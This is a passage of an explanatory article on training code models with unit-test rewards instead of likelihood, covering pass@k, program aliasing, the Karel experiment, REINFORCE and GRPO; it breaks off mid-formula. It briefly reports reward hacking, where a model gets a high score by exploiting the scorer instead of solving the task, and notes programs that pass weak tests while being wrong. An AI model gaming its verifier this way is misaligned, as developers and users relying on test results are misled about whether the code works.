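# Training code models on test results instead of likelihood

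## What is being trained, and what counts as a correct program?

A code model is a language model that produces computer programs, usually from a request in ordinary English. Its developers first train it to imitate code that people have written, by adjusting it to give that code high probability. Since late 2024 the leading developers have also relied heavily on a second kind of training, in which the model writes programs, a computer runs them against tests, and the results determine how the model changes. Code suits this training better than most kinds of text because developers can run it to find out whether it works.

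For example, a small task might have the prompt "Write a function average(numbers) that returns the average of a list of numbers." The task comes with a reference solution and three unit tests. The reference solution is a program that somebody has written and taken as correct. Each unit test is a short check that calls the function on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one.

```
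# reference solution
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)

# unit tests
assert average([2, 4, 6]) == 4
assert average([5]) == 5
assert average([1, 2]) == 1.5
```

Real datasets contain tasks of this form. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python write 974 such tasks, each with a short description, a working function and three tests. The median function is five lines long. When the task is to fix a bug in an existing software project, the reference solution is a patch, called the gold patch, and the tests usually come from the project itself.

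### Training on the reference solution

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into pieces called tokens, such as `return`, `sum`, a bracket or a run of spaces. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave Codex, an early OpenAI code model, extra tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, so the same code took about 30% fewer tokens.

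Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After `return sum(numbers)`, a decent model puts a lot of probability on the division sign, some on a line break, and almost none on the word "banana". These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the many adjustable numbers inside it, written θ in formulas.

The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Likelihood training, also called maximum likelihood or cross-entropy training, raises that product for a given reference text. Because logarithms turn a product into a sum, trainers work with those. If x is the prompt and w₁, …, wₘ are the tokens of the reference solution, the quantity to make small, the loss, is

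L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to m.

Suppose the reference solution has ten tokens and the model gives each of them probability 0.9. The loss is then 10 × 0.105, or about 1.05, and the whole program has a probability of about 0.35. At each of many small training steps, the software calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves them all in the direction that lowers it. The loss doesn't depend on what the program does, so training doesn't require running the code.

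Pretraining applies this loss to enormous collections of text. For Codex, Chen and colleagues took models that OpenAI had already pretrained on general text and continued training them on 159 gigabytes of Python files from public repositories. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes afterwards and applies the same loss to chosen pairs of task and solution. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two practical differences from pretraining. Trainers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions, and they usually take steps ten to a hundred times smaller. Even a small amount of data can help substantially at this stage. Austin and colleagues fine-tuned on only 374 of their tasks and gained about 10 percentage points at most model sizes.

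To generate a program, software picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the program ends. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At zero it always picks the most likely one, but at any higher temperature the same prompt can produce a different program each time. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards for their own actions, therefore treat the model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over the programs it may write. One complete attempt drawn from the policy is called a rollout.

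### Training on the test result

Suppose the model produces three rollouts for the averaging task. The first repeats the reference solution. The second adds up the numbers in a loop and divides by how many there are. The third uses `//` instead of `/`, which in Python divides and rounds down to a whole number. The first two pass all three tests. The third correctly returns 4 and 5 in two of the tests, but returns 1 for [1, 2], where the test expects 1.5.

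The simplest test reward for a program y on a task x is

R(x, y) = 1 if y passes every test for x, and 0 otherwise.

The rounding version therefore gets no reward, just like a program that crashes immediately. The loop gets the same reward as the reference solution, although it shares little of that solution's text. The reference solution does not appear in R. Somebody may have used it to work out the expected outputs, but training does not need it once the tests exist.

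Whatever decides the reward is called the verifier; here it is the test suite. The aim of training is to raise the average reward over the model's own rollouts,

J(θ) = Σ p(y | x) R(x, y),

where the sum runs over every program y that the model could write. There are far too many to list, so trainers estimate the average from a sample. With a reward of 1 or 0, J has a plain meaning: it is the probability that one sampled program passes the tests, known as the pass rate. A model that writes the reference version 20% of the time, the loop 10% of the time, and failing programs otherwise has a pass rate of 0.3.

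Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the general name for training a model on its own sampled answers, using scores from an automatic check. For code, this means running large numbers of unknown programs safely, which likelihood training doesn't require. Chen and colleagues needed to run generated programs only for evaluation, but they still built an isolated environment with its own firewall rules so that the programs could not damage the host machine or send data out.

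### Intent, specification and tests

Chen and colleagues call a program functionally correct if it passes a set of unit tests. Most of the field uses this definition, which is workable but weaker than functional equivalence. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs on all valid inputs, however differently they are written, and no finite set of tests can establish that for a function with unlimited possible inputs. The loop and the reference solution are equivalent, leaving aside rounding in the last decimal place. A program that returns the median (the middle value of the sorted list, or the midpoint of the two middle values when the list has even length) is not equivalent to the reference, but it returns 4, 5 and 1.5 for the three test inputs, so it passes every test and earns a reward of 1. For the list [1, 2, 9], it returns 2 where the reference returns 4.

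Is the median program wrong? That depends on which of three standards one holds it to.

- **What the user wants.** Someone summarising house prices may well prefer the median, and someone splitting a restaurant bill certainly does not.
- **What the specification covers.** The specification is the written description of the task. "Average" usually means the sum divided by the count, but people use the word for the median too. The prompt also leaves the empty list open. There the reference solution crashes with a division by zero, while the user may have hoped for a 0.
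- **What the tests check.** They cover three inputs, none of which separates the mean from the median, and none of which is empty.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, makes the same point with a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could reasonably keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every repeated number and return [1, 3, 4]. A single test on that list would settle which is correct, provided somebody thought to write it and knew which answer the user wanted. Lahiri considers knowing what the user wants the bottleneck, because only the user can judge whether a specification is right. This seems correct, and it limits what better testing can achieve. Extra tests bring the check closer to the specification, but they cannot fix a specification that missed the user's intent, whereas asking the user can. Lahiri reports a small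 study in which a tool generated test cases at points of likely ambiguity and 15 professional developers approved or rejected them. The share of AI-written code that the developers judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

Gaps of this kind turn up in the standard datasets. Austin and colleagues found that some of their own task descriptions were too ambiguous for even a careful human to resolve, such as a request "to count the number of squares in a rectangle". Some tests also required behaviour the description never mentioned, like converting a decimal to a whole number before returning it. After they edited part of the collection by hand, the same model's success rate on 100 tasks that exist in both versions rose from 63% to 79%, so many of the earlier failures were due to flaws in the tasks.

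Austin and colleagues partly remedy this by including the three tests in the prompt along with the description, which makes the tests part of the specification. When the tests are hidden, as they often are in training, the model has only the description to go on. A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, such as one that computes the median when the user wanted the mean, and a false negative is a correct program that the tests reject.

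### Measuring success with pass@k

Since sampling is random, a single attempt says little about a model. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. One could estimate it by drawing k programs and looking, but the result would swing widely from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead sample a larger number n of programs for each task (they used 200), count the number c that pass, and compute

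pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n without putting any back, all turn out to be failures. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

If n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, then seven programs failed. There are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five of those seven, and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five of the ten. The chance of drawing only failures is 21/252, or 0.083, so pass@5 is 0.917. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.3, which is the estimated pass rate. Chen and colleagues show that using this rate to estimate pass@5 as 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives 0.832, is biased and too low on average.

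Pass@1 measures how often a user who takes the first answer gets a correct program, while pass@100 measures how often someone could get one by generating a hundred programs, given a reliable way to pick out a correct one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each, Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. Scores also depend on temperature. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts help when only one of them has to succeed.

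### From database queries to DeepSeek-R1

Training on execution results is older than large code models. In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to turn questions into database queries. The conditions in a query can come in any order, so likelihood training penalised correct queries whose order differed from the reference. For the conditions, they replaced the reference text with a reward from running the query, and accuracy rose from 57.1% to 59.4%. They also noticed that a wrong query can return the right result. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) made a similar change for a small teaching language. Many different programs can satisfy one specification, which they called program aliasing.

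Kulal and co-authors used pass@k in 2019, and Codex helped make it the standard measure in 2021, though Codex itself was still trained on likelihood. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then used unit tests to train a pretrained model for Python, with a reward that depended on the kind of failure. There too, test results provided some of the training signal that reference code provides in SFT.

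The name RLVR comes from a different line of work, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made standard, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) kept that objective but replaced the learned preference model with a checking function. Lambert recalls that the method was originally going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fits mathematics, where problems have single right answers, better than code, where a test can accept many different solutions. *Tülu 3* applied RLVR only to mathematics and to following precise instructions, and left code for later.

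Large-scale use of verifiable rewards on code came in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*, which ran answers to programming-contest problems against predefined tests. It trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same task. One variant, R1-Zero, skipped SFT, so verifiable rewards replaced both the reference solutions and the preference model in its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which built the models, had found that learned reward models are susceptible to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scorer instead of solving the task. The company kept learned preference models for general requests, such as writing, because no test suite can grade those answers.

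## Why does a high likelihood not mean a correct program?

A model can give the reference solution a fairly high probability and still write mostly broken programs. One reason is that many different programs satisfy the same specification, so the probability of the reference solution is a poor guide to the probability that the model writes a correct program. Another is that the loss weights every token equally, although a few tokens often decide whether a program works. The training data also causes problems, because the model is trained only to continue partial programs written by other people, and some of those programs have bugs.

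### Many correct programs, one reference

Even the averaging function has many correct versions. A programmer can rename a variable, store the sum before dividing, or write out the loop. Likelihood training raises the probability of the one version in the dataset. Probabilities sum to 1, so the increase must come from other programs, some of which may also be correct. Bunel and colleagues named this problem program aliasing.

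A model can give the reference program a higher likelihood than another model does and still write correct programs less often. Suppose a task has 100 equivalent correct programs, one of which is the reference. Model A puts 0.9 of its probability on correct programs, spread evenly over all 100, so the reference gets 0.009. The rest goes to wrong programs. Model B puts 0.1 on the reference and 0.9 on wrong programs.

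| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| Log probability of the reference | −4.71 | −2.30 |
| Probability of writing a correct program | 0.9 | 0.1 |

B has a higher likelihood than A, and about half the loss, but it writes a working program one time in ten. A would score far higher on good tests.

The likelihood of a reference program does not account for functional equivalence. For a fixed reference probability, the loss is the same whether the model assigns the remaining probability to equivalent programs or to programs that crash. Replacing the reference with an equivalent program usually changes the loss, even though the task is the same.

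This claim concerns only the loss on one task with one reference. The same parameters serve every task, so a likelihood-trained model that has seen loops elsewhere may well write one here instead of reproducing the reference. Likelihood can also still carry some information about correctness. Tests give equivalent programs the same reward, but they also give it to inequivalent programs that agree on the tested inputs, as the median program did.

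### The Karel experiment

Bunel and colleagues measured the effect of switching a model's training from reference programs to test results. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The robot can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers, and the program can check for markers and obstacles. Karel has loops and conditionals but no variables.

The researchers generated one million training programs at random and ran each on random grids. For every program they kept six pairs of grids, each showing the state before and after a run. The network received five pairs as its specification and had to write a program that reproduced them. The researchers held back the sixth pair to catch programs that fitted only the first five. A program counted as correct if it reproduced all six pairs.

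In one of their examples, two programs make the robot put down a marker, move and turn left. The first repeats this four times, and the second repeats it for as long as the robot's cell has no marker. On an empty grid, both trace the same square and stop. If the robot starts on a marker, however, the second program does nothing. The two are therefore aliases for a specification that shows only the empty grid, but they are not functionally equivalent. Any specification that consists of only a handful of examples can have such aliases.

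All the reward-trained models started from the likelihood-trained one, because training on rewards from scratch did not reach high performance. The first method was REINFORCE, which samples programs from the model and raises the probability of those that earn a reward. After likelihood training, a model tends to produce the same few programs repeatedly, so sampling is wasteful. The second method used beam search, which builds programs token by token and keeps only the most likely partial programs at each step. The model was then trained on the rewards of the programs left at the end. Beam search also chose the programs at test time, so training and testing matched more closely.

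| Training | Top program correct | A correct program in the top 5 | A correct program in the top 50 | Top program identical to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 71.91% | 79.56% | 86.37% | 39.94% |
| Reward, REINFORCE | 68.39% | not reported | not reported | 34.74% |
| Reward, beam search | 75.72% | 79.29% | 83.49% | 8.21% |
| Beam search, with an incentive for varied programs | 76.20% | 82.09% | 85.86% | 31.25% |
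| Beam search, with incentives for variety and short running time | 77.12% | 82.17% | 85.38% | 32.17% |

After training, the model solved more tasks with plain beam search, but its exact matches with the reference fell from 39.94% to 8.21%. Judged only by exact matches, it would have seemed much worse.

The collapse in exact matches overstates the aliasing problem, though. The model's top candidates had become variations of a single program, padded with moves that cancel out, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. Padding doesn't lower the reward, but it rules out an exact match. The incentive for variety reduced the padding, and exact matches went back up to 31.25% with slightly better accuracy. The gain in correct programs was modest, at 3.8 percentage points. A likelihood-trained network with a larger decoder reached 73.67%, achieving nearly half of that gain without any rewards.

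Likelihood training did fairly well in the experiment. For about 32% of the tasks, the likelihood-trained model's first choice was correct but different from the reference, so training on a single reference per task had not limited it to copying. It also stayed ahead at the top 50, by 86.37% to 83.49%, which matters to anyone who can check that many candidates. It also beat REINFORCE, so the right objective was not enough without a good method of optimizing it.

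On a small dataset of 10,000 programs, beam search raised accuracy from 12.58% to 25.28%, while REINFORCE reduced it to zero. Beam search also raised exact matches from 8.93% to 17.63%. Aliasing can't explain the rise in exact matches, because a model that only switched to other correct versions would match the references less often. Bunel and colleagues interpret the gain as a more efficient use of scarce data.

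### Resemblance to the reference

Aliasing also undermines the older practice of grading generated code by its similarity to a reference program. The best-known similarity score, BLEU, comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words or symbols that two texts share. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for programs from the largest Codex model. In their plots for four randomly chosen tasks, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

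In the averaging task, for example, the incorrect version with `//` would get an excellent BLEU score because it differs from the reference by only one character, while the correct version with a loop would get a poor score.

Resemblance to a reference program can still be useful, because it can reflect differences in quality that tests miss. Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, accept that good alternatives can score low on text overlap. But they also found that models working in an existing project often rewrite a function that the project already provides. Such code can pass every test and still be a nuisance to maintain. They therefore measure how many of the project functions and variables used in the reference also appear in the model's program.

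### Every token counts alike

In another constructed example, only one of a program's 20 tokens determines whether it works. In the averaging function, this might be the choice between `/` and `//`. The other 19 are choices such as variable names, where the alternatives work equally well.

Model C gives every token of the reference program a probability of 0.9, so the log probability of the whole program is 20 × log 0.9, or −2.11. Model D gives the 19 harmless tokens 0.99 each but the decisive one only 0.2, for a total of 19 × log 0.99 + log 0.2, or −1.80. D has the higher likelihood, but it writes a correct program only 20% of the time, compared with 90% for C.

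Both this fault and the previous one occur because a problem can have more than one correct program. If the reference were the only correct program, its probability would be the pass rate, and a higher likelihood would always mean a better model. The second example also shows that a model can gain likelihood on parts of a program that don't affect whether it is correct.

Further training would push D hardest at the decisive token, because the logarithm is steepest where the probability is low. Raising that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 1.50, and D's programs go from usually failing to usually working. In a 500-token program, though, raising each of the 499 harmless tokens from 0.900 to 0.903 lowers the loss by more, 1.66, and improves only the style.

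One wrong operator can break a whole program, whereas a reader can usually recover from one wrong word in an essay. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this problem "token fragility". *FGIT* (2025) offers one remedy that keeps likelihood training. A stronger model writes incorrect solutions, and fine-tuning then concentrates on the segments where errors matter.

Likelihood and correctness don't always improve together during training. DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model on solutions to contest problems. After about 50,000 steps, its loss on held-out solutions began to rise, which normally means that a model has started to memorise. But the share of problems it solved kept improving well beyond that point. The paper hypothesises that the model was moving probability from unusual solutions to typical ones,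 which would greatly increase the loss on unusual held-out solutions but also make the model more likely to produce a typical working solution.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports the same pattern in a model trained for about 150 passes over ten billion tokens of mostly Python code. The loss on held-out text began to rise early, but scores on coding benchmarks typically declined only later. The paper's proposed explanation is that overconfidence about inessential tokens does little harm to the finished program. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but either would make the loss a bad guide to when to stop training.

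### How well does probability predict correctness?

Researchers usually use AUROC to measure how well a model's probabilities for the programs it writes distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 when every correct program scores higher than every wrong one.

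*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI and Google models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,711 tasks. Its basic score is the geometric mean of the program's token probabilities, which adjusts the probability of the whole program for length. The paper compares this score with others based only on the weakest point in the program. The table gives the range over the five models.

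| Score | Java | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.551–0.638 | 0.580–0.761 | 0.529–0.678 |
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.599–0.705 | 0.705–0.783 | 0.602–0.679 |
| Certainty at the least certain position | 0.632–0.674 | 0.766–0.797 | 0.623–0.712 |
| Agreement in behaviour among several programs | 0.628–0.701 | 0.829–0.859 | 0.674–0.840 |

On Java, the average is only slightly better than chance. The least likely token does better than the average in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language, and the third score, which depends on how the probability is spread over the candidates at a position, does better in all 15. We would expect this if a few tokens decide the outcome. In the constructed example, models C and D score 0.90 and 0.91 by the average, but 0.9 and 0.2 by the least likely token. *Code Is More Than Text* reports similar results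 for an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. In C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, mean probability scored between 0.50 and 0.59, while a measure based on the five most uncertain tokens scored between 0.63 and 0.69.

The method in the last row of the table addresses aliasing. Bouchard and colleagues had the model write ten more programs for the same task, then used a second model to predict which of them would behave alike. The score is high if most of the programs do the same thing, even if they are written differently. This roughly adds up the probability of equivalent programs instead of using the probability of a single program's text, and it helped a great deal on Python.

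A program's average probability also depends on its language and style. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on 2,254 files from GitHub. Across 18 models, perplexity was low for Java and high for shell scripts, and comments raised it slightly. Java has a lot of boilerplate that any decent model can predict, but predicting it doesn't show that the logic is correct. Bouchard and colleagues suspect that SQL's rigid syntax may similarly produce high confidence whether or not the query is right.

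Comments are an extreme case. For Qwen3-14B, *Code Is More Than Text* computed the five-token score separately on code and on comments. The AUROC was 0.716 for code and 0.375 for comments. The comment result is worse than chance, meaning that programs were correct more often when the model was less confident in their comments. Likelihood training still gives each comment token the same weight as each operator.

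Probability is still some guide to correctness. *AlignCoder* (2026) cites studies that found a moderate link between low perplexity and correct code, and notes that unusual but correct styles weaken the link. Chen and colleagues had a version of Codex write 100 programs per task and then chose one. Choosing at random solved 37.7% of the tasks, choosing the program with the highest average log probability solved 44.5%, and choosing with the unit tests solved 77.5%. Average log probability therefore gave about a sixth of the improvement that the unit tests gave. Choosing by the sum of the log probabilities could be slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because a sum favours short programs.

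A model's internal activations may also contain better information about correctness than its output probabilities do. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained small classifiers to predict correctness from the activations of open models. The best reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, which Bouchard and colleagues also used for Python, though with different models. Klassert needed test results to train the classifiers, and they were less accurate on other kinds of task.

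These measurements show that text probability is still a poor guide to correctness in capable models, but they are only indirect evidence about likelihood training. Commercial models have been through several kinds of training, and the studies score the models' own programs instead of human references, so the measurements don't show how much of the mismatch comes from the likelihood objective.

### Practising on someone else's beginnings

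During likelihood training, the model predicts each token of a reference program from the reference tokens before it. When it writes a program, it continues from the tokens it has already written. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

If a model follows the reference with probability 0.99 at each of 200 tokens, only 13% of its programs will match the reference to the end. A program that differs from the reference can still be correct, but after the first difference the model has to continue a text that training on this reference didn't cover. If it begins the averaging function with `total = 0`, it needs to write a loop, while the reference only shows how to complete `return sum(numbers)`. If it has already made an error, the reference contains no example of noticing and fixing it.

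According to Kotti and colleagues, Ding and co-authors analyzed 100,000 code completions and found that errors in a prompt often carry over into the completion. An error in the model's own earlier lines could plausibly have the same effect. Training on rollouts avoids the mismatch, because the model continues its own earlier output and receives a reward based on the result. Bunel and colleagues discuss exposure bias and aliasing, but reward training addresses both at once, so the Karel experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from addressing each one.

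### Bugs in the references

Likelihood training raises the probability of whatever is in the dataset, including the mistakes. Contest sites record which submissions passed, so the mistakes can be counted. The training set in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* has an average of 493 C++ submissions per problem, and only 27% of them are correct. For Python, 47% are correct.

The DeepMind team kept the wrong submissions but labelled them. Each problem description in training stated whether the solution that followed was correct, and at test time the prompt always specified a correct one. The model was also trained to predict correctness as a side task. With ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples, these changes raised the share of problems solved from 6.8% to 10.6%. With a million samples, the share rose only from 22.4% to 23.2%. Without labels, the wrong submissions seem to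 have made correct programs rarer in the model's output but eliminated few of them.

Most training code comes with no such labels. *CraftRTL* (2024), which trained models to write the hardware language Verilog, found that training loss fell steadily while pass rates on individual problems swung up and down. The failed programs generally took the right approach but had seemingly trivial errors. The paper attributes this mainly to having no way to check that the solutions in its data were correct.

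Cleaner data can help even when the training objective is still likelihood. Chen and colleagues continued training Codex on correctly implemented standalone functions, and the share of HumanEval tasks it solved at the first attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. The new data was also more similar to the test tasks, so the whole gain can't be attributed to correctness.

### The case for likelihood

In the first example, likelihood disagreed with the tests because the dataset allowed only one reference. If the dataset instead contains all 100 correct programs equally often, the average loss can't fall below log 100, or 4.61, because no model can give all of them a high probability at once. Model A's average loss of 4.71 is close to that minimum, while Model B's is infinite because it gives no probability to 99 of the programs. Likelihood now ranks Model A above Model B, as the tests do.

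This holds in general. If q is the distribution that the references come from and p is the model, the average loss is

H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q), the entropy, measures how varied the references are, and training can't change it. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the references' distribution, and it is zero only when the two match. If every reference is correct, the probability that the model writes a correct program is at least e^(−KL). For model A, the divergence is 4.71 − 4.61, or about 0.105, so this lower bound is e^(−0.105), or 0.9, which equals its pass rate.

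With enough varied and correct references, likelihood training learns the distribution of correct code, and aliasing stops being a problem. This guarantee is hard to use in practice, because small losses add up. An excess loss of 0.01 per token becomes 5 over a 500-token program, which guarantees only an e^(−5) chance of a correct program, less than 1%. Developers also rarely know H(q), so they can't tell from the loss how close the model is to the minimum. And most datasets offer one solution per task, so the model has to learn the variety from other tasks.

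Training on more reference solutions does seem to help. In *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022) trained models to solve school mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. The model sampled extra solutions during training, and those that produced the right answer were added to the reference solution as training targets, along with the usable beginnings of some wrong ones. On one dataset, pass@100 rose from 35.5% to 44.5%. The best loss they tried was ordinary likelihood, summed over all the targets. They still had to run the programs to find the correct ones. They also had to remove trivial variants, such as solutions with an added multiplication by 1, which were much like the padded Karel programs. Performance suffered badly when these variants stayed in.

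Having many reference solutions creates its own problem. Contest problems come with hundreds, and likelihood training pushes a model to cover them all, whereas a contestant needs only one that works. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* compares this to the difference between recall and precision in a search engine. After the AlphaCode team switched to an objective that lets the model largely ignore tokens to which it assigns low probability, the share of problems solved with ten submissions from 1,000 samples rose from 10.6% to 12.4%.

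Likelihood's other advantage is that it provides more feedback. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* points out that every token in a batch contributes to the update in next-token training. A 500-token reference gives the model 500 corrections, each tied to a position, without running any code. A test result is a single pass or fail for the whole program, with no indication of which token caused it. If all of a model's attempts fail, they all get the same pass-or-fail reward, but a reference still gives the model a working program to learn from.

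## How does a pass or a fail change the model?

Likelihood training works because the loss changes smoothly with the model's parameters, but test results don't. Suppose the model has written the averaging function with `//` and failed. If a parameter moves by a millionth, the program's text stays the same, and so does the result. A larger move might replace `//` with `/`, and then the reward jumps from 0 to 1. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) notes that test results and compiler errors are both non-differentiable, meaning that they have no slope to follow.

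Reinforcement learning gets around this by changing how often the model writes each program, which does vary smoothly.

### From a reward to a gradient

In the average reward, J(θ) = Σ p(y | x) R(x, y), only the probabilities p depend on the parameters. The reward R is a fixed number for each program, so nobody needs to differentiate it. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter moves, we get

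∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇p(y | x).

Trainers can estimate this sum from samples if each term is weighted by the program's probability. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log p = ∇p / p, provides that weight:

∇J = Σ p(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log p(y | x).

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own programs, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling programs, running the tests, and averaging R ∇log p over the sample. Researchers call this the score-function gradient, or REINFORCE, after an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992.

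Moving the model's parameters along ∇log p(y | x) makes program y more likely, and a likelihood step on y follows the same direction. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, only the sampled programs that passed get such a step. Failing programs still tend to lose probability as the passing ones gain it.

### Why trainers subtract a baseline

This estimate is correct on average but noisy. If every program the model can write for a task passes, there is nothing left to learn, yet the formula still raises the probability of whichever programs the model happens to sample. These changes cancel out only over many samples.

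Trainers reduce the noise by subtracting a number b, the baseline, from each reward. The difference R − b is the advantage: how much better a program did than expected. Subtracting b leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled program, because

Σ p(y | x) b ∇log p(y | x) = b Σ ∇p(y | x) = b ∇(Σ p(y | x)) = b ∇1 = 0.

For example, suppose a program passes (reward 1) if it uses `/` and fails (reward 0) if it uses `//`, and the model picks each with probability 0.5. If a single parameter sets that probability through a logistic function, the gradient of the log probability is +0.5 for `/` and −0.5 for `//`. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate from one sample is 0.5 for a pass and 0 for a fail, which averages 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the average reward, a pass gives 0.5 × 0.5 and a fail gives (−0.5) × (−0.5). Both equal 0.25, so any single sample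 gives the exact gradient.

When the model chooses between a passing and a failing program, using the average reward as the baseline reduces noise if the pass rate is below two thirds but increases it above that. Help matters most at low pass rates, where a baseline also lets the model learn from failures. A failing program then has a negative advantage (its reward minus the baseline), so training lowers its probability directly.

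### One training step

For tasks where the model writes a single program, a training step goes like this:

1. The model writes several programs for each task in a batch. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 attempts per problem and 32 problems per update, with the temperature at 1.
2. Software extracts the code from each answer, which may also contain reasoning and explanations. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) finds the program by looking for the markers that open and close a code block.
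3. An isolated environment, or sandbox, runs the program with the tests. It needs a time limit, because generated programs sometimes loop forever, and a memory limit. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) allows 10 seconds and 2 gigabytes for short Python tasks.
4. The verifier converts the outcome into a reward.
5. The trainer subtracts the baseline to get an advantage for each program.
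6. The trainer multiplies each program's ∇log p by its advantage, averages the results, and moves the parameters in that direction.

The model then writes new programs and the cycle repeats.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements a basic version of steps 3 and 4 in a Python function of about twenty lines. The function writes the program and tests to a temporary folder, runs them for up to three seconds, and returns 1 or 0. The textbook warns that a real system also needs a hardened sandbox without network access and a security review.

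Details of the sandbox can affect the reward. If the time limit is too short, correct but slow programs fail. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) therefore allows three times the reference solution's running time, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. An overloaded machine can also make a correct program time out, which is one reason *AM-Thinking-v1* spreads the work over many machines.

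In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), models wrote several candidate tests for each task, and the developers kept the ones that agreed most under majority voting.

### Comparing programs for the same task

The baseline should reflect how hard the task is, since passing an easy task is less informative than passing a hard one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual method in RLHF, trains a second large model, called a value model or critic, to predict the reward from each point in the text. Le and colleagues also trained a critic for code, to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass.

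GRPO doesn't need a critic. It samples a group of G programs for one task and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Suppose 2 of 8 programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing program has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46, and the six negative ones add up to −3.46 before rounding.

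The group average depends on the sampled program because it includes that program's own reward. Lambert shows that this doesn't matter much, because the program's reward minus the group average equals its advantage against the other programs' average, multiplied by the constant (G − 1)/G. Dividing by the standard deviation has a bigger effect. If only 1 of the 8 programs passes, its advantage is +2.65, so rare successes on hard tasks count for more. Lambert notes that some researchers leave the division out.

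In GRPO, every token in a program gets the same advantage, but comparing programs within a group still helps training find the one operator that decides whether the averaging function works. If all 8 programs start with the same line, the advantages on that line sum to zero and its updates cancel out, apart from adjustments for program length. Updates remain only where the programs differ. If the two passing programs contain `/` and the six failing ones contain `//`, training raises the probability of `/` at that position. If the passing programs also happen to call their variable `total`, training raises the probability of that name too, and only further groups can correct the mistake.

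### Keeping the updates small

Writing and running programs is slow, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. *DeepSeek-R1* generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, with one update for each. By the last update, the model differs from the one that generated the outputs.

To correct for this, PPO and GRPO use the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it. They then limit how far the ratio can usefully move. For each token, the quantity to maximise is

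min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

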